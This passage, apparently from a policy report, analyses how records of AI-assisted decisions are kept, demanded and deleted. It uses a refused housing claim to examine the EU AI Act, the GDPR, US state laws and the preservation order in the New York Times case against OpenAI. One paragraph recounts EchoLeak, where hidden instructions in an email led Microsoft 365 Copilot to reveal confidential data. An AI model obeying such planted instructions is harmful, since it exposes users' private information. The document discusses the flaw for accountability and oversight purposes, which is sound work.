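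OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, less than two weeks after the first message, but the logs may have been deleted by the time the report reached the Australian government. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Under a 30-day limit, an unflagged log from 18 June would have been deleted in mid-July, nearly eight weeks before the report arrived. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible where a customer has a no-logging agreement.

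EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that meant hidden instructions in an email could make it reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public notices don't explain why the assistant obeyed. It may have mistaken the hidden text for a user's request, or recognised the text as suspicious and complied anyway. Without the logs and the model's reasoning, outsiders can't tell which happened, so they can't judge whether the fix addressed the cause.

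A housing claim is small enough that one person could read the whole run in an afternoon if the traces survive, without a thousand pages of analysis from a model. The ombudsman can also usually require the agency to hand over its files, which METR and Redwood couldn't do at OpenAI, but that helps little if the contractor deleted the log a year ago.

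## What the law requires to be kept and deleted

The contractor may not have broken any law by deleting the log. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on records of this kind, but it lets companies delete logs after as little as six months. Its duty to keep logs also doesn't yet apply to systems like the housing agency's. Data protection law requires the agency to delete personal information it no longer needs.

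Suppose the agency is in an EU country. The Act's strictest record-keeping rules apply to "high-risk" uses of AI. Annex III lists many of these uses, including systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so it would cover the housing system.

### Who has to keep what

The Act divides most duties between a provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. The contractor is probably the provider and the agency the deployer. If the agency had commissioned the system and put it into service under its own name, it would be both.

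| Part of the Act | Duty | Minimum period | Who can demand the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | The provider writes technical documentation before supplying the system, and keeps it up to date | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service (Article 18) | Competent authorities that give reasons (Article 21) |
| Article 12 | The provider builds the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime | See Articles 19 and 26(6) |
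| Article 19 | The provider keeps the logs it controls | Six months | Competent authorities that give reasons (Article 21) |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer keeps the logs it controls | Six months | Competent authorities, with which deployers must cooperate |
| Article 73 | The provider reports serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and investigates them | None stated | The report goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act |
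| Article 86 | The deployer explains a decision to the person it affects | None stated | The affected person |

The documentation describes the system in general. Under Annex IV, it covers the system's purpose and version, how its components fit together, the arrangements for human oversight, the test results and later changes. Years later, the ombudsman could learn from it that every refusal was supposed to go to a clerk, but nothing about this applicant. The logs might mention her, but they can be deleted much sooner. Mahale points out that the documentation is kept twenty times as long.

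Six months is only a minimum. Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep logs for "a period appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. If people can challenge a benefits decision for a year, six months seems too short. A contractor who noticed only the six-month minimum would have deleted the log eight months before the ombudsman asked for it.

Both log duties also cover only the logs that a company controls. The contractor controls the harness's log, and the agency controls its own approval entries. The model company supplies only a component of the housing system, so neither duty covers its copy of the exchange.

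The 2026 amendments could help the contractor because they make breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines, according to the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site. That article requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The contractor would therefore have some legal backing when it asked the model company for exact version numbers. It would have less backing for requesting a copy of every exchange, because the Act doesn't clearly require the contractor to have one.

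### An explanation now, the logs later

Mahale notes that the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, but the duties to keep documentation and logs, which could support an explanation, don't begin until 2 December 2027.

The official text of the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, confirms these dates. It postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 11, 12, 18, 19, 21 and 26. Articles 73 and 86 are in Chapter IX, so they began to apply on the general date of 2 August 2026. Lawmakers said they postponed those sections because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

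If the agency had refused the claim on 3 August 2026, the ombudsman's questions would have arrived fourteen months later, on 3 October 2027, still two months before the Act requires anyone to keep a log.

It is less clear that the applicant could use her right in the meantime. Article 86 covers decisions based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III. But Article 6, which makes the systems on that list high-risk, is in Section 1, so it also applies only from December 2027. The agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then. The applicant could reply that Annex III already lists benefits systems, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

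Article 111(2) is a bigger problem for her. If a high-risk system is already in service when the high-risk rules begin, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this could exempt the agency from Article 86 for another four years. The preamble to the amending law explains the exemption in terms of product requirements and certification, which suggests that lawmakers weren't thinking of individual rights. No court appears to have settled either point.

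Mahale's dates are therefore correct, but this applicant may not yet have an enforceable right. The same doubts apply to the provider's duty under Article 73 to report and investigate serious incidents.

### What an explanation has to contain

Where Article 86 applies, the affected person can obtain a "clear and meaningful" account of what part the AI system played in reaching the decision, and of the decision's main elements, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*.

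The agency could reply that the system drafted a refusal from the applicant's documents and the tax register, that a clerk approved it, and that her rent was over the limit. This might well satisfy Article 86, but she wouldn't learn that the system had never opened her landlord's letter. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must allow people to challenge a decision effectively. On that view, the agency should list the documents the system used, because otherwise she can't know what to challenge.

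She may have a better chance under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which doesn't depend on how the AI Act classifies a system. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion article from AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR provides an equivalent right.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the GDPR right in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested that the company could explain how far different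 data would have changed the result. The housing applicant wants almost exactly this, since she is asking whether the corrected rent would have led to an award.

However, this part of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and the agency would point out that a clerk approved the refusal. In an earlier case from 2023, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The applicant could argue that the clerk relied on the draft refusal in the same way. The applicant's rights might depend on evidence of what the clerk could see and do in those six seconds.

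The GDPR, which Mahale didn't analyse, narrows the gap in the timetable because it already requires organisations to be able to show that they handle personal data lawfully. But it doesn't specify what an AI system's log has to contain.

### What a lawful log can leave out

Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, helping the provider monitor the system after release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, so the provider of a benefits system largely decides what to record.

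The contractor might produce a log like this one.

| Entry | How it serves the purposes of Article 12 | What the ombudsman still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02, register query succeeded | Shows whether the connection is reliable | Whether the income figure reached the model that wrote the refusal |
| 14:03, model timed out | Reveals a fault that may create a risk | Whether anyone had approved the use of a fallback |
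| 14:03, "FB2" produced a draft | Shows how often the fallback runs | Which documents it received, and whether it was allowed to see the landlord's letter |
| 14:05, draft approved | Shows that the review step ran | Whether the clerk had read anything or could have rejected the draft |

A regulator could use thousands of these entries to find out how often the main model fails. They are much less useful for judging a single refusal, because they lack the links and legal labels that Janssen considers necessary. Janssen considers Article 14 the stronger legal reason to include them, because it requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system and override it. An agency will struggle to use its records as proof of oversight if they don't show that the clerk had the means to intervene.

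Mahale treats the three purposes as an upper limit on how detailed the logs have to be. That may be too strong, because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* also requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. A regulator could argue that a system that decides benefits should keep enough detail for an appeal. The contractor could argue that totals and error reports are enough, and nothing in the Article clearly rules that out.

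The ombudsman may not be able to demand the log under the Act, because Article 21 gives access to competent authorities. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents kept under the Act through the market surveillance authority. Ireland, for example, has named its Ombudsman as one of these bodies. These bodies also keep any powers they have under national law, so an ombudsman who can already require the agency's files would probably use that power first.

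The amendments also let the EU's AI Office order companies to preserve data. This power covers only the systems the office supervises, mainly those where one company or group made both the model and the system, and those built into very large online platforms. The housing contractor and the model company are separate businesses, so the office couldn't use this power here.

### Standards that refer back to the law

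Technical standards could settle what a log should contain. Once the EU publishes the reference of a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

Mahale found this route circular. Article 12 leaves the details open, and the European Commission's 2025 request to the standards bodies requires the logging standard to "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12" but names no log contents of its own.

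The resulting draft, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment until 20 August 2026. Mahale hadn't read it, since drafts at that stage aren't public, and found no harmonised standard for the AI Act in the Official Journal. The draft may contain the detail that the request doesn't ask for, so the objection is only that nothing requires it. The standard could specify exactly which events a benefits system should record, or just restate the three purposes at greater length, and either would do what the Commission asked.

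An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers the same subject. Its stated scope includes common logging capabilities and requirements, and an information model (a shared structure for log entries). In 2025 it reached the draft stage at which national standards bodies vote. Even a detailed final version wouldn't by itself give the contractor a presumption of compliance in the EU, because only harmonised European standards do that. The agency could still use it in a contract, by requiring the contractor to follow a named edition and adding the fields that an ombudsman would need.

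### Rules in three American states

The best-known state laws on advanced AI are mainly about catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require an outside audit. If a developer redacts a published safety document, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

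New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A wrongly refused housing claim would hardly count as an incident in either state.

Employment rules offer a closer comparison because they cover decisions about individuals. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, eight times the EU's minimum for logs. New York City requires yearly independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. The auditor compares how often a tool selects people from different groups, which can reveal discrimination but not why the tool rejected a particular candidate. Since January 2026, Illinois House Bill 3773 has required employers to notify people of AI use in hiring and similar decisions. Recipients then know there may be a record to ask about, but the law doesn't specify what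 that record must contain.

Official principles are even less specific. The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists auditability as a principle, but it isn't a law and gives the housing applicant no right to a file.

### Marked content and recorded decisions

The AI Act also requires labels on AI-generated content, which people sometimes confuse with records of decisions because both involve "provenance". Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the labelling rules have applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk. Under Article 50, providers must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. Systems that were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Commission has published guidelines and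 that there is a voluntary code of practice on marking.

One way to mark a file is to use the standard from C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies. The software that creates the file attaches a signed statement about its origin, for example that a generative model produced it and that someone later edited it. The statement includes a fingerprint of the content.

If the contractor's software had marked the refusal letter this way, the ombudsman could verify that the file came from that software and that a model had written the text. The mark wouldn't show which documents the model had read or whether the clerk reviewed the draft. Printing the letter would also remove it.

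The confusion matters more when a person writes the letter. Suppose the system only scored the claim, and the clerk wrote the refusal himself because the score was low. The text wouldn't need a mark, although AI had largely decided the outcome. A clerk might also decide a claim alone and ask a model to write the letter. The mark on that letter could be accurate and still mislead readers about who made the decision.

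### The duty to delete

Every extra record of the refusal may hold a copy of the applicant's payslips. Under the GDPR, the agency may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose, a principle called data minimisation. It may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. People can also ask an organisation to erase data about them, but it can refuse if it still needs the data for a legal duty, a public task or a legal claim.

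The GDPR sets no general retention period, so the agency has to choose one and justify it. If people have twelve months to complain and the ombudsman usually takes three more to request a file, the agency has a good reason to keep the evidence for at least fifteen months. The possibility that the evidence might be useful one day is a much weaker reason. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise, so it doesn't override these rules.

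The applicant could also use the GDPR to prevent a deletion. If the agency no longer needs her data but she needs it for a legal claim, she can require the agency to keep it without otherwise using it. That would protect the log only if she knew the log existed before the agency deleted it. Otherwise she depends on the agency's ordinary retention period.

The conflict with privacy is also smaller than it first appears, because many of the records that make a log readable contain almost no personal data. These include the codebook, old versions of the permission rules, the model's instructions and the decision to allow a fallback. The agency can keep them for decades without keeping anyone's payslips.

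Trade secrets are a separate reason for withholding records. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the court held that a company that relies on trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, authorities can inspect a high-risk system's source code only on a reasoned request, after other methods have proved insufficient. The contractor could therefore reasonably refuse to publish its ranking formula. It seems to have much less reason to withhold from the applicant the list of documents the system read in her case.

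Zero-retention (no-logging) contracts with model companies can reduce the number of copies, but they don't prevent the contractor from saving the same text in the harness before sending it. The agency also loses an outside copy to compare with the harness's record, though a second logger inside the agency's own systems could provide a replacement.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

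A court can suspend ordinary deletion. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, claiming they had infringed its copyright by training models on its articles. The newspaper wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced its work, and feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get around its paywall would delete the evidence.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order overrode OpenAI's stated practice of erasing deleted chats within 30 days. It applied to ordinary ChatGPT accounts and many business customers, but not to ChatGPT Enterprise or to customers with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI objected that the order harmed the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

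OpenAI's general duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September, after about four and a half months, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. Logs already saved under the order stayed available for the case, and OpenAI had to keep preserving data from accounts that the news organisations identified. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

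A company can therefore keep a promise to delete data only when the law allows deletion, and customers whose data OpenAI had never stored were safer than those relying on later deletion. The case also shows the problem with deciding late what to keep. Nobody could tell in advance which conversations mattered, so the first order covered nearly all of them, and the parties needed months to agree on something narrower.

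The housing agency has a much easier task. When someone appeals or complains, it can suspend deletion of that person's file and ask the contractor and the model company to do the same. All three must be able to find the person's data, which is another use for a shared claim number.

### Ways to keep less

Redaction removes sensitive details and keeps the rest. The agency could give a researcher the log without names, addresses or medical information. But if it deletes the applicant's name everywhere, nobody can tell that the register query and the refusal concern the same person. Replacing her name with the same random code throughout preserves the connection, though people who know her circumstances might still recognise her. Redaction also changes a document's fingerprint. To let an outsider check the remaining parts, the agency would have to fingerprint each field separately when it creates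 the record.

Sealed storage keeps everything but restricts who can read it. The agency could encrypt the payslips and give the key to a separate office, which opens the file only if an investigator shows a good reason. This preserves far more information for questions nobody foresaw. But because the data still exist, someone could steal them, a court could order the agency to open them, and the agency must still justify keeping them. When the retention period ends, the agency can destroy the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. Losing the key by accident before then would also make the evidence unreadable.

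The third option is to delete the document and keep only its hash. If the applicant still has the file she uploaded, the agency can calculate its hash again and confirm that the system received exactly that file. A new scan of the same paper payslip won't match, because the image will differ slightly. If no copy of the original file survives, the agency can't recover its contents from the hash.

A hash can also reveal the data it was made from. If the applicant's rent is a whole number of pounds below 3,000, someone who finds its hash can quickly hash every possible rent and find the match. The agency can prevent this by adding a long random value to the figure before hashing it, and storing that value elsewhere. If the agency later destroys both the figure and the random value, the hash reveals practically nothing. The hash can then stay in the chain, so the deletion doesn't invalidate the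 hashes on everyone else's records.

For the housing claim, the agency could combine these methods.

| Material | How to keep it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Codebook, permission rules, model instructions and the approval of the fallback | Readable | No privacy reason to delete it |
| Receipt for the refusal | Readable by the staff who handle complaints | When nobody can challenge the decision any longer |
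| Applicant's documents and the text sent to the models | Sealed | At the same time, or later if a case is open |
| Entry naming the two closed documents | Sealed separately | At the same time |
| Hashes | In the chain, with their random values stored elsewhere | Destroy the random values along with the documents |

Even under this plan, some questions will come after the agency has deleted the files. A tenants' group might ask several years later whether the system overlooked photographed documents. Before deleting the files, the agency could count how many of each type the system left unread, and keep those totals without any names. The totals would answer the tenants' group if somebody had thought to count photographs.
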